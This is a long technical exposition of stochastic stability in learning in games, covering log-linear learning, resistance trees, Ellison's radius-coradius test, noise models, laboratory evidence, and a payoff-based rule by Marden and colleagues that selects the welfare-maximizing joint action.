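A game without a potential shows what the trees add. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, places players on a ring, where each of them plays a game with three actions against both neighbours. "Everyone plays A", "everyone plays B" and "everyone plays C" are the only recurrence classes. If just two actions are compared at a time, B risk-dominates A, C risk-dominates B and A risk-dominates C, so pairwise comparisons go round in a circle. Under log-linear learning, the best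 trees are:

| Root | Arrows | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All A | B → C → A | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| All B | C → A → B | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| All C | A → B → C | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The players therefore play B nearly all the time when the noise is small. All B is the hardest of the three to leave, even though it has the lowest payoffs. The method favours high welfare only if the designer of the rule makes the resistances depend on welfare.

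### Why the tree with the least resistance wins

Young's theorem follows from an exact formula, the Markov chain tree formula, which holds at any noise level. This time, each tree connects all the states of the process, not just the recurrence classes. The weight of a tree is the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Let q(x) be the total weight of all trees rooted at state x. Then the long-run share of x is

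μ(x) = q(x) / (sum of q over all states).

*Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) proves it by swapping arrows between trees. The idea is to show that the flow out of each state x equals the flow in:

Σ_y q(x) P(x → y) = Σ_y q(y) P(y → x), where y runs over all states other than x.

Each term on the left corresponds to a tree rooted at x plus an arrow out of x. In the resulting diagram, every state has exactly one outgoing arrow, and the only loop goes through x. Each term on the right corresponds to a tree rooted at y plus the arrow from y to x, which gives a diagram of the same kind. Every such diagram appears exactly once on each side, because deleting the arrow out of x recovers the tree on the left, and deleting the loop's arrow into x recovers the tree on the right. Both sides therefore add up the same products.

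The formula applies to every finite chain that can get from any state to any other, as *The combinatorics of hopping particles and positivity in Markov chains* (2022) stresses. All the formula's terms are positive, so large terms can't cancel, which matters when the noise is small. A tree with total resistance r has a weight of order εʳ. The number of trees doesn't change as ε shrinks, so q(x) is of the same order as the weight of the least-resistance tree rooted at x.

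The coordination game is small enough to check by hand. Its four joint actions are the corners of a square, and each side is a possible move. Removing any one side leaves a tree, so each root has four trees. For a given root, all four trees have the same resistance.

| Root | Resistance of each tree | Exact share relative to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 2 | 1 |
| (B, B) | 3 | ε |
| Each mismatch | 5 | ε³ |

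The powers of ε in the last column equal the differences in resistance.

The resistances in the table also equal 5 − Φ, since Φ is 3, 2 and 0 at these joint actions. A similar relation holds in every potential game under log-linear learning. If agent i moves from a to a′, the resistance of the move minus the resistance of the reverse move is Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(a′), which equals Φ(a) − Φ(a′). Reversing all the arrows on the path from a′ to a in the tree of least resistance rooted at a gives a tree rooted at a′. The new tree's resistance minus the old one's is Φ(a) − Φ(a′). So the least resistance of a tree rooted at a, plus Φ(a), is the same for every joint action. The joint actions with the lowest tree resistance are therefore those with the highest potential, which agrees with the Gibbs distribution.

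Trees over all states can be enormous, but only the recurrence classes matter for the limit. A state outside them can't have the lowest tree resistance. From such a state, the noise-free process can reach some class with zero resistance, while any tree rooted at the state must include a transition with positive resistance out of that class. Moving the root into the class removes that resistance. Within a class, every state can reach every other with zero resistance, so they all have the same tree resistance. For a payoff-based rule with 10¹⁷ states, the task is then to identify the recurrence classes and the lowest-resistance paths between them. Marden and colleagues prove their welfare result in this way.

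### The radius and coradius test

With ten recurrence classes, each root has 10⁸ possible trees. A computer can find the best tree without listing them all, but a proof about a whole family of games needs a simpler method. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison, 2000) provides a test based on two numbers, and Norman restates this test.

The basin of attraction of a recurrence class is the set of states from which the noise-free process is certain to end up in that class. The radius of the class is the least resistance of any path out of its basin. Every other state has a path of least resistance to the class, and the coradius is the largest resistance among these paths. If the radius is larger than the coradius, all stochastically stable states are in the class.

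Once the process enters the class, it stays in the class's basin for a time of order at least 1/ε^radius. When it is away from the class, it takes a time of order at most 1/ε^coradius to return. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the fraction of time spent away goes to zero as ε goes to zero. In the coordination game, (A, A) meets this condition because it has radius 3 and coradius 2. The expected wait to reach it is of order at most 1/ε², wherever play starts.

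The coradius can overstate how long the process takes to reach a class through intermediate ones. Suppose three classes X, Y and Z lie in a row, and the process can move only between neighbours. Every move has resistance 2, except the move from Z back to Y, which has resistance 3. Z has radius 3, but the path to it from X has total resistance 2 + 2 = 4, so Z fails the test. Because the process can stop at Y, it doesn't have to wait for an uninterrupted trip from X to Z, which would take a time of order 1/ε⁴ to occur. It reaches Y after a time of order 1/ε², stays there for about as long and then has a reasonable chance of moving on to Z. Ellison's "modified coradius" accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate class from the path's resistance, which here gives 4 − 2 = 2. Z passes the modified test, and the expected wait is of order 1/ε².

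The tree method also shows that Z is stochastically stable, since Z has a resistance of 4 and the other two classes have 5 each, but it doesn't give a waiting time. However, a class can be stochastically stable and still fail both versions of Ellison's test.

### Noise that is small but not zero

At a fixed noise level, the share of time spent in each state also depends on the number of trees and the constants in the transition probabilities. If the process spends 1,000 × ε times as long in one state as in another, the second state is stochastically stable, but the process spends more time in the first until ε drops below 0.001.

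Factors like this can become very large when there are many players. Miękisz studies a square grid on which each player plays a game with actions A, B and C against four neighbours. Everyone earns slightly more when all play B than when all play C, B risk-dominates each of the other actions, and all B is the stochastically stable state. Yet on a large enough grid, nearly everyone plays C over a range of low noise levels. When the payoff difference between B and C is negligible, a single player who deviates from all C lowers the potential by 4, whether they switch to A or B. A player who deviates from all B lowers it by 4 by switching to C but by 8 by switching to A. All C therefore has more nearby joint actions with almost the same potential, and each additional player adds more of them. Nearly everyone switches to B only when the noise falls below a threshold that depends on B's payoff advantage.

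In a related game, action A is worse than both B and C whatever the neighbours do, so players choose it only by mistake. Yet its presence makes nearly everyone play C at intermediate noise.

With many players, the share of time spent at any exact joint action also stops being a useful measure. If each of 1,000 agents independently departs from its usual action 1% of the time, all of them play their usual actions at once only about 0.004% of the time. Miękisz therefore calls a joint action "ensemble stable" if each player sticks to its part most of the time, even if the whole group rarely does so at once. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, also replace the usual definition, looking for the outcome with the largest long-run share of time under a given model of mistakes.

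The limit also doesn't show how long it takes to reach the stable state. Jaleel and Shamma regard this as a serious gap for engineered systems with a limited lifetime, which may spend much of that lifetime getting there. Ellison's test gives the order of the waiting time, but finding the actual number of rounds requires a separate calculation.

### The number of players

Even when the noise does go to zero, the stable state can depend on how many players there are. Miękisz (2004), in *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, analyses another three-action game on a ring of n players under log-linear learning, with a payoff parameter α below 0.5. The least resistances are:

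- from all A to all B: 2 + 2α
- from all B to all C: 4
- from all C to all A: 3 + (0.5 − α)(n − 2)

The first two don't depend on n because, once one player has switched, the neighbours follow without losing any payoff. The third grows with n because a player with one neighbour on A and the other on C still prefers C, and loses 0.5 − α by switching to A.

The best tree for all B uses the first and third moves, and the best tree for all C uses the first and second. The tree for all B therefore has lower total resistance when the move from C to A has lower resistance than the move from B to C. At α = 0.4, these two moves have equal resistance when n = 12. With 10 players, the trees have resistance 6.6 for B and 6.8 for C, so all B is stochastically stable. With 14 players, they have resistance 7.0 and 6.8, so all C is stochastically stable. A designer who tests a rule on a small group therefore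 can't assume that a larger group will settle on the same joint action.

The result can affect efficiency. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo that Miękisz reviews, agents meet in random pairs, and the action with the higher average payoff spreads. One equilibrium is efficient and the other is risk-dominant. In very small populations, the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable, because it takes two mistakes to leave it and only one to leave the efficient equilibrium. In larger populations, the efficient equilibrium is stochastically stable. But Miękisz proves that if agents revise almost one at a time and the noise stays at a fixed low level, a large enough population again mostly plays the risk-dominant action. Reducing the noise restores the efficient equilibrium, but adding still more agents then brings back the risk-dominant action.

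### Which limit comes first

Taking the noise to zero and then the population to infinity can therefore give a different answer from taking the limits in the opposite order. Sandholm's survey has an example, based on work by Binmore and Samuelson, in which agents copy others who earn high payoffs and occasionally switch actions at random, at rate ε. An agent earns 1 when both agents play the same action, 2 for playing action 0 against action 1, and 3 for playing action 1 against action 0. In equilibrium, two-thirds of the agents play action 1, and the average payoff is 5/3.

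With 100 agents and ε = 0.1, the population is usually close to this mix. At ε = 10⁻⁵, all 100 agents play action 1, each earning 1, about 4.6% of the time, and at ε = 10⁻⁷ they do so 83% of the time. Once all agents play the same action, copying changes nothing, so they keep playing it until one switches at random. When random switches are rare enough, the wait for one is longer than the time the population takes to drift to unanimity by chance. In a very large population, drifting to unanimity is so unlikely that the mix persists. The agents therefore end up at the equilibrium mix if the population goes to infinity first, but all play action 1 if the noise goes to zero first. Sandholm considers the large-population limit more relevant for most economic settings, where random switches may not be especially rare.

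Log-linear learning avoids this problem in a broad class of cases. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) considers large populations choosing between two actions with rules, such as log-linear choice, that pick the better action with high probability when noise is small. Both orders of limits then select the same state, and so does taking the two limits together. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) shows that the order also doesn't matter for copying rules if at least one agent is committed to each action, because there is then always somebody to copy. For populations with more than two actions, *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2015) began analyzing large populations at fixed noise and left the comparison of the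 two orders to later work.

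## Does the result survive other timing and other kinds of noise?

Log-linear learning leads agents to the joint actions with the highest potential, but the proofs so far assume that the game has an exact potential and that only one agent revises at a time. They also assume that this agent can switch to any of its actions, that it knows exactly what payoff each would give, and that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff lost. Few real systems meet all of these conditions, so it matters which of them the result depends on.

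### When several agents revise at once

Suppose a random set of agents revises in each round, each applying the log-linear formula to the joint action from the round before. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterized the stochastically stable states for any such schedule. The tree method still works, but the resistance of a move is now the total payoff the revising agents give up relative to their best replies to the old joint action. If different sets of revising agents could produce the same move, its resistance is the smallest of their totals.

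Agents who revise together all respond to the same situation and can get in each other's way. Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, shows how bad this can get in load balancing games, where each job wants a machine with a low total load. There are m machines and lm − 1 jobs of size 1, for some whole number l, and any set of jobs may revise at once. The best allocation puts l jobs on every machine except one, which gets l − 1. But the jobs can get from any allocation to any other in three steps with zero resistance:

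1. Some machine has at least l jobs, and the emptiest machine has at most l − 1. All the jobs on the fuller machine move to the emptiest one at the same time. Each expects a load of at most l there, which is no worse than its current load.
2. The machine they left is now empty, so all jobs move to it, each expecting to be alone.
3. All the other machines are now empty. Every job that belongs on one of them in the target allocation moves there, again expecting to be alone.

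Every allocation is therefore stochastically stable, even the one with all lm − 1 jobs on a single machine. Its maximum load is (m − 1/l) times the optimum, which approaches the worst possible ratio, m, as l grows. When only one job revises at a time, Penna lists an upper bound of 3/2 on this ratio, which Mamageishvili and Penna had already tightened to 4/3.

A stochastically stable state can still be rare. Suppose there are two machines and three jobs, and each job revises with probability p in every round, picking at random between equally good machines. As the noise goes to zero, the odds that all three jobs are on the same machine go to p / (12(1 − p)). They share a machine 43% of the time at p = 0.9, about 8% at p = 0.5 and about 1% at p = 0.1. Penna also notes that bounds of this kind can be too pessimistic if agents revise rarely.

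The example also depends on ties. With three jobs on two machines, a job on the fuller machine loses nothing by moving, because it faces a load of 2 either way. With four jobs, the balanced loads are 2 and 2, and a job that moved would face a load of 3. In that case only the balanced allocations are stochastically stable, even if any set of jobs can revise at once.

Ties can also make a bad equilibrium more stable than a good one. One of Penna's examples, rescaled, has three machines and jobs of size 6, 5 and 5, plus six jobs of size 1. In the best allocation, each machine has one large job and two small ones, for loads of 8, 7 and 7. Either small job on the fullest machine can move without loss, and if both move at once, further best replies can lead to any other allocation. In a worse equilibrium, the two jobs of size 5 share a machine, the small jobs share another, and the job of size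 6 has the third to itself. The loads are then 10, 6 and 6, and any job that moves loses at least 1. So only equilibria of this kind are stochastically stable, with a maximum load of 10 instead of 8. In larger examples of this type, even the best stochastically stable allocation is nearly as bad as the worst equilibrium any load balancing game can have.

The timing of revisions does less harm when agents gain by making the same choice. Suppose n agents choose among several links to the same destination, and the users of a link share its cost equally. If one link costs n and another costs 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the expensive one, because each agent pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone to the cheap link. Penna proves that if one link is cheaper than all others, the only stochastically stable outcome is for everyone to use it, whichever sets of agents revise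 together. This result doesn't hold for every network in which agents start from different places. In a two-agent example, a joint action that isn't an equilibrium is stochastically stable, and it costs 5 while the optimum costs 3.

Marden and Shamma show that learning again selects potential maximizers if revisions are rare enough. Each agent revises independently with probability εᵏ, where k is a constant. A move by one agent then has a resistance of k plus the payoff that agent gives up, while a move by two agents has a resistance of 2k plus the payoffs they both give up. All trees have the same number of arrows, so a tree with even one joint revision has at least k more resistance from timing than a tree with none. If k is large enough, this extra resistance outweighs any differences in payoffs, and the trees with the least resistance are the same as in ordinary log-linear learning. The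 drawback is that nobody revises in most rounds.

Engineers may not need this. Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi (2014) point out in *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* that agents can take turns without a coordinator if each has its own clock that goes off at random times. Two clocks almost never go off at the same moment. But if news of a change takes time to arrive, an agent may still respond to an action that another agent has already dropped.

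### When agents can't switch to every action

A robot can usually move only to nearby positions. The obvious adaptation is to apply the log-linear formula to the actions currently within reach, but this can change the result. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives an example in which both agents always receive the same payoff:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
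| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The row agent can always choose either row. The column agent can't move directly between L and R and has to go through M.

Without this restriction, the best joint action, (D, L), is stochastically stable. Leaving it for (U, R) has resistance 10, because the row agent gives up 10 by switching to U. In the other direction, the column agent gives up only 9 by switching from R to L, and the row agent then gains by switching to D.

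With the restriction, the path from (U, R) to (D, L) has resistance 18. The column agent gives up 9 by moving from R to M and another 9 by moving from M to L, because at M it could return to R and earn 9. The path from (D, L) to (U, R) still has resistance 10, so the agents end up at (U, R), even though they have identical interests and only one of their moves is unavailable.

Marden and Shamma's solution is binary log-linear learning. The revising agent draws one action at random from those within reach and compares it only with its current action:

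probability of switching = exp(β × new payoff) / (exp(β × new payoff) + exp(β × current payoff)).

At (U, M), an agent that draws L now compares 0 with 0. The 9 that R would have earned doesn't enter the comparison, so this step has zero resistance. The resistance of the path from (U, R) to (D, L) is back to 9, and (D, L) is stochastically stable again.

Muralidharan and colleagues give the full conditions under which this rule selects only potential maximizers in potential games: each agent must be able to get from any of its actions to any other in some number of steps, and to reverse every step. If the options within reach depend only on the agent's own current action, the long-run share of joint action a is exactly proportional to exp(β Φ(a)) times the product, over all agents, of the number of options each agent draws from. An agent with many options is less likely to draw any particular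 one, and the product compensates for this, so detailed balance holds. In the example, the column agent has two options at both L and R, so the agents spend e^β times as long at (D, L) as at (U, R).

Because the rule compares only two payoffs, it can also work when agents see only what they earn, not what their other actions would earn. In the payoff-based version that Shamma describes, each agent keeps a baseline action and the payoff it last earned with it. It usually plays the baseline action and occasionally tries another at random. It then adopts the new action or returns to the old one, with odds that depend exponentially on the two payoffs. If nobody else experiments at the same time, this is the same comparison as in binary log-linear learning. If two agents experiment together, neither can tell how much of the change in its payoff it caused, so experiments have to be rare. This version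 still selects the maximizer of Φ and requires a potential game.

### Games without an exact potential

According to Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, log-linear learning can fail to select potential maximizers as soon as the potential isn't exact. An example shows how little it takes. Both agents receive the payoff in the table:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 6 | 0 |
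| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 4 |

The easiest way out of (A, A) is for agent 1 to give up 3, and the easiest way out of (B, B) is for agent 2 to give up 1. (A, A) is harder to leave, so it is stochastically stable. Now suppose agent 2's controller records payoffs in a unit ten times smaller, so that all its numbers are ten times larger. Leaving (A, A) still has resistance 3, but agent 2's way out of (B, B) now has resistance 10. The easiest way out of (B, B) is now for agent 1 to give up 4, so (B, B) becomes stochastically stable, even though the agents still agree on which joint action is best. The stable state also changes if both agents use the same unit but agent 2's β is ten times as large as agent 1's, so a designer has to coordinate the agents' noise levels.

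If a game is close to a potential game, one might hope for a result that is close to the Gibbs distribution. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure the distance d between two games by the largest difference between what an agent gains from a solo move in one game and in the other. They show how to find the nearest potential game by convex optimization. If Φ is its potential and N is the number of joint actions, each joint action's long-run share differs from its Gibbs share by at most

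(eˣ − 1) / (eˣ + 1), where x = 2βd(N − 1).

They also prove that every stochastically stable state has a potential within 4d(N − 1) of the maximum.

These bounds are weak because of the factor N − 1. In a two-agent example from Candogan and colleagues with d = 2, the second bound allows a shortfall of 24, but the potential ranges only from −4 to 6, so the bound excludes no outcome. With ten turbines and five settings each, βd would have to be about 10⁻⁸ to guarantee that every share is within 0.1 of the Gibbs share. The true shares may be much closer than the bound guarantees, but relying on this would require a separate argument.

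A tiny change in payoffs can matter a lot as the noise goes to zero but very little otherwise. Candogan and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns a small amount θ at one joint action and would earn 0 by switching. If the agent always switches to better actions, it stays there when θ is positive, but play cycles forever when θ is negative. Under log-linear learning with β = 5 and θ = 0.01, however, the agent picks the better action only 51% of the time. The sign of θ matters only when β is large compared with 1/|θ|.

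Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, find a sharper result for high noise. They separate the potential part of a game from its cyclic part, which they call "harmonic". If all agents are equally likely to revise, the long-run distribution at small β is the Gibbs distribution of the potential part, up to an error of order β². This holds for any finite game in which all agents have the same number of actions. The harmonic part makes play circulate but, to first order, doesn't change how much time the process spends at each joint action.

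Their smallest game involves two vehicles at an intersection. Each announces high or low priority, the higher one goes first, and vehicle 1 goes first in a tie. The vehicle that waits loses 1. Averaged over what the other might do, announcing high instead of low gains a vehicle 1/2, so the potential part is half the number of vehicles announcing high. The exact shares can be compared with the Gibbs shares for this potential:

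| Announcements | Exact, β = 0.5 | Gibbs, β = 0.5 | Exact, β = 5 | Gibbs, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 19.3% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Only vehicle 1 high | 25.4% | 24.6% | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Only vehicle 2 high | 23.9% | 24.6% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Both high | 31.4% | 31.6% | 49.7% | 85.4% |

The approximation is good at β = 0.5 and useless at β = 5. Lin and colleagues don't attempt a theorem for large β, which is where log-linear learning would normally be used to find an optimum. (Welfare isn't at stake in this game, since exactly one vehicle waits whatever they announce.)

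### Corrupted payoffs and unreliable links

An agent may also misread its payoffs. In the coordination game from the earlier sections, switching lowers an agent's payoff by 3 at (A, A) and by 2 at (B, B). Suppose a revising agent observes this difference with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The agent then leaves (A, A) in at least 0.13% of its revisions and (B, B) in at least 2.3%, however large β is, because raising β makes it respond more sharply to what it observes, including the error. To reduce the noise further, the agent has to average several readings before it chooses.

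Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, study errors in what agents learn about each other. Agents on a network choose 0 or 1 and want to match their neighbours. Each report of a neighbour's action is wrong with probability q < 1/2. If agents respond to the average over many reports, the payoff difference they see is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the long-run shares are exactly those of ordinary log-linear learning with β multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 10% of reports wrong, the factor is 0.8, and raising β by a quarter offsets the errors. If each report is instead lost with probability q, the factor is 1 − q.

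Agents that respond to a single report don't get this simple result. Suppose two linked agents receive wrong reports 10% of the time and β is very large. The revising agent copies the reported action, so the two match 90% of the time, and raising β further can't improve on that. Agents that averaged their reports would almost always match. Akyol and Vasconcelos show that the process with single reports is generally not reversible, so it typically has no Gibbs formula. They also show that when β is small, its choice probabilities agree to first order with those of the averaged version. As the number of reports per revision grows, the long-run shares approach those of the averaged version.

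If some links are more reliable than others, averaging weights each link in proportion to its reliability. In a pure matching game, it is still best for everyone to choose the same action, but when neighbours give an agent conflicting incentives, the new weights could change which joint action has the highest potential.

Muralidharan and colleagues ask how reliable links must be for binary log-linear learning to keep selecting potential maximizers. They show that it is enough for the odds of a link failing to shrink as fast as the probability of the worst mistake. In the coordination game, where the worst mistake loses 3, this strict condition requires odds of at most e⁻¹⁵, or about one in three million, at β = 5. If links failed more often, an agent with missing information might make moves that would otherwise be extremely rare, and this could change the outcome.

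### Which mistakes are likely?

In many economic models, agents make all mistakes equally often. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) compares this with log-linear choice. When mistakes are equally likely, each has resistance 1, so only the number of mistakes matters. Under log-linear choice, a mistake's resistance is the payoff the agent loses by making it. In the two-agent coordination game, it takes one mistake to leave either equilibrium, so both are stochastically stable when mistakes are equally likely, while log-linear learning selects (A, A).

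Small changes in the form of the noise can matter too. If agents misread payoffs with normally distributed errors, as above, and these errors shrink towards zero, the resistance of a mistake grows with the square of the loss. Under log-linear learning, a path on which agents lose 2 twice has more resistance than one on which an agent loses 3 once (4 against 3), but with squared losses it has less (8 against 9).

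*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses a game in which the form of the noise affects a whole population. Twenty people each choose a or b, and each earns more when more of the others make the same choice. Group A prefers everyone to choose a, and group B prefers everyone to choose b. The table gives the total payoff at each of these outcomes in three versions of the game, and the outcome that each kind of noise selects. Mistakes are "directed" when people deviate only towards the action their own group prefers.

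| Group sizes (A, B) | Total if all play a | Total if all play b | Equally likely mistakes | Log-linear mistakes | Directed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 9 | 9.24 | 10.76 | all b | all b | all b |
| 12, 8 | 9.28 | 10.72 | all a | all a | all b |
| 15, 5 | 9.70 | 10.30 | all a | all b | all b |

Only directed mistakes select the outcome with the higher total in all three versions. In the third version, group B is small but cares strongly about b. Unlike equally likely mistakes, log-linear mistakes reflect how strongly people care.

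Hwang and Rey-Bellet find a similar effect in bargaining, where two populations settle on a convention for dividing a sum. Log-linear mistakes lead to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If people also deviate only towards conventions that would benefit them, the division becomes more equal. This restriction rules out some moves away from an equal split that ordinary log-linear mistakes allow, those started by people who will end up worse off.

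Bergin and Lipman generalized this problem in 1996. As Lim and Neary report, they showed that a suitable model of mistakes can select any equilibrium if the probability of a mistake can depend on the current state. Suppose one of n agents revises at a time, and choose any recurrence class of the noise-free process. Let agents make mistakes with probability εᵏ inside this class's basin of attraction and with probability ε everywhere else. Leaving the basin takes at least one mistake of probability εᵏ, so the class has a radius of at least k. From any state outside the basin, at most n mistakes, one per agent, bring play into the class, so its coradius is at most n. If k is larger than n, the radius exceeds the coradius, and by Ellison's test the class contains all the stochastically stable states.

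So we can't predict which outcome will last just from knowing that mistakes are rare. Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists have to find justifiable restrictions on how mistakes occur. One candidate, which the log-linear formula assumes, is that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, but whether they do is an empirical question. The theorem is less of a problem for engineered agents, because a designer can choose how they make mistakes so as to select a good outcome, as in some payoff-based rules.

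### How people actually deviate

In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) observed people playing coordination games on networks in a laboratory. Each participant was linked to some of the others, their neighbours, but didn't know the structure of the network or the others' payoffs. In 96% of decisions, participants chose the best reply to what their neighbours had just done. They deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, which supports the idea behind log-linear choice. Some participants deviated more than others, but there was little evidence that deviations clustered in time or among neighbours.

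Lim and Neary ran their experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong, in twelve sessions of twenty people, four for each version of the game. The students played 200 rounds, and after each one they learned how many people had chosen each action and what they themselves had earned. They deviated from the best reply in 7.6% of decisions on average, and did so less often as the session went on.

These deviations differed from log-linear mistakes in several ways. When a was the best reply, people in group B, who preferred b, deviated in 18% to 35% of decisions, depending on the version, while people in group A deviated in 1% to 7%. A person who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while a person who had just played a best reply deviated in only 3% to 4% of decisions. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome.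 Agents in log-linear learning don't deviate for this reason, since they don't try to influence anyone.

Lim and Neary also tested the effect of payoffs directly. Under log-linear choice, people should deviate less often when the best reply earns more, and more often when the alternative earns more. Overall, they found the first effect but not the second, and no session clearly showed both. This is weaker evidence against payoff-sensitive mistakes than it may seem, because the two effects are hard to separate in this game. Whenever one more person chooses a, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls. The evidence that deviations were directed and persistent is stronger.

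The two experiments may have produced different results on clustering in time because their participants had different information. Lim and Neary's participants knew everybody's payoffs and could see that a few persistent people might tip the whole group, while Mäs and Nax's had much less reason to think so.

The groups in Lim and Neary's experiment moved between the basins of different equilibria 5 to 27 times per session. They eventually settled on b in the first version of the game and on a in the other two, where the total payoff is lower. Equally likely mistakes would select the same outcomes, although the participants' mistakes were clearly not equally likely. But two hundred rounds are too few to show which outcome would last in the long run.

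Rare deviations can decide what a group does, even when nearly everyone plays a best reply. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, give an example with twenty people on a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on each side. Half of them get a bonus of 1 for choosing red and the other half for choosing blue, and everyone gets 1 for each neighbour who matches. If everyone starts with their preferred colour and then always plays a best reply, nobody ever changes. But if two people near each other switch from blue to red by mistake, others follow until the whole circle is red. With a bonus of 3, the deviations don't spread. In their experiments, 96% of decisions were best replies, yet a model without deviations failed to predict what the groups did, and adding random deviations improved the predictions a lot.

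Other experiments cast doubt on the noise-free part of the models. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that participants didn't simply play best replies to the last round. Simulations matched the laboratory results only when they used the rule participants had actually followed. Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, report that experienced participants coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoffs even though the other was risk-dominant. Participants' reactions to deviations also challenged the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

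## How can agents that see only their own payoffs find the best joint action?

The payoff-based version of log-linear learning still needs a potential game, and it selects the joint action with the highest potential, which may not have the highest welfare. The welfare-maximizing rule, which Marden and colleagues first circulated in 2011 and published in 2014, has neither limit. Its agents know only their own past actions and payoffs. If the noise is small and every group of agents can affect someone outside it, the agents spend most of their time at a joint action with the highest welfare, even if it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

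### The rule

All payoffs are at least 0 and strictly below 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The designer sets the noise level ε and a constant c, which is at least the number of agents n. In each round, all agents act at the same time:

1. A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c. With probability ε^c it experiments, which means that it picks one of its other actions at random.
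2. A discontent agent picks any of its actions with equal probability.
3. Each agent receives its payoff u. If a content agent played its benchmark action and received exactly its benchmark payoff, nothing changes for it.
4. Every other agent makes the action it just played and the payoff u its new benchmark. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

At ε = 0.001, an agent that reaches step 4 becomes content about half the time if its payoff is 0.9, 3% of the time if it is 0.5, and 0.1% of the time if it is 0.

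After the first round, an agent's benchmark is always what it did and earned in the previous round. Ten turbines with five settings each can therefore be in 10¹⁰ states (5¹⁰ joint actions times 2¹⁰ combinations of moods), far fewer than the 10¹⁷ that come from counting every combination of settings, power levels and moods.

Step 4 doesn't compare the new payoff with the old one, so a content agent can become discontent after its payoff rises. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) call this unintuitive in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*. If another agent's move raises an agent's payoff from 1/3 to 4/5, the agent becomes discontent 75% of the time at ε = 0.001. In their variant, a content agent keeps its old benchmark if an experiment doesn't raise its payoff, and becomes discontent only if its payoff drops while its own action stays the same. The variant still selects the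 joint actions with the highest welfare, so selecting them doesn't require agents to become discontent when their payoffs rise.

### Why total welfare matters although nobody observes it

Suppose all agents are discontent and happen to play the joint action a. Each agent decides whether to accept by looking only at its own payoff, and these decisions are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

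ε^(1−U₁(a)) · ε^(1−U₂(a)) · … · ε^(1−Uₙ(a)) = ε^(n−W(a)).

Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, and the sum depends only on welfare, the total of the agents' payoffs. For example, suppose three agents receive 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 at one joint action and 0.7 each at another. The first agent prefers the first joint action, but welfare is 2.0 there and 2.1 at the second. At ε = 0.001, the probability that all three agents accept is therefore about twice as high when they play the second.

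Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, turn this multiplication into a method of its own. Their agents play at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, each agent broadcasts a single bit, which is 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and 0 otherwise. Among the rounds in which every agent sends a 1, the joint action a appears with a frequency proportional to

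ε^(−W(a)) = exp(β W(a)), where β = ln(1/ε).

This is the Gibbs distribution with welfare in place of the potential. Log-linear learning produces it only if a designer has chosen payoffs that make the potential equal to welfare, whereas here it holds exactly, in any game and at any noise level. When the random rounds are over, each agent commits to the action it played most often in the unanimous rounds. For this to give the best joint action, the best one has to be more frequent than all the others combined, so ε must be small enough. (It also has to be the only best one, since agents might otherwise commit to parts of different joint actions.)

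Agents following the welfare-maximizing rule don't broadcast anything. An agent that hasn't accepted keeps choosing at random, which eventually changes the payoff of an agent that has. The second agent then has to decide again, and will probably become discontent. So a joint action lasts only if all the agents accept it, which has the same effect as waiting for a unanimous round.

### The theorem and its proof

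A state is settled if all agents are content and each agent's benchmark payoff equals what it earns when all play their benchmark actions. Marden and colleagues prove that, in a game with interdependence, the stochastically stable states are exactly the settled states whose joint action maximizes W.

The proof uses the tree method. Without noise, discontent agents never become content, because all payoffs are below 1, which makes ε^(1−u) zero. In a settled state, everyone repeats their action forever, so each settled state is a recurrence class by itself. The states in which all agents are discontent form one more class, D. If only some agents are discontent, the state can't last, because their random play spreads discontent to the others (the next section explains why). With N joint actions, the recurrence classes are therefore the N settled states and D.

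The moves between these classes have the following resistances:

- **From a settled state to D: c.** Nothing changes until somebody experiments, which has resistance c. One experiment is enough, because the agent that experimented can then become discontent at no further resistance, and discontent spreads from there.
- **From D to the settled state at a: n − W(a).** The agents can play a by chance with zero resistance, and each agent i then has to accept its payoff, which has resistance 1 − Uᵢ(a).
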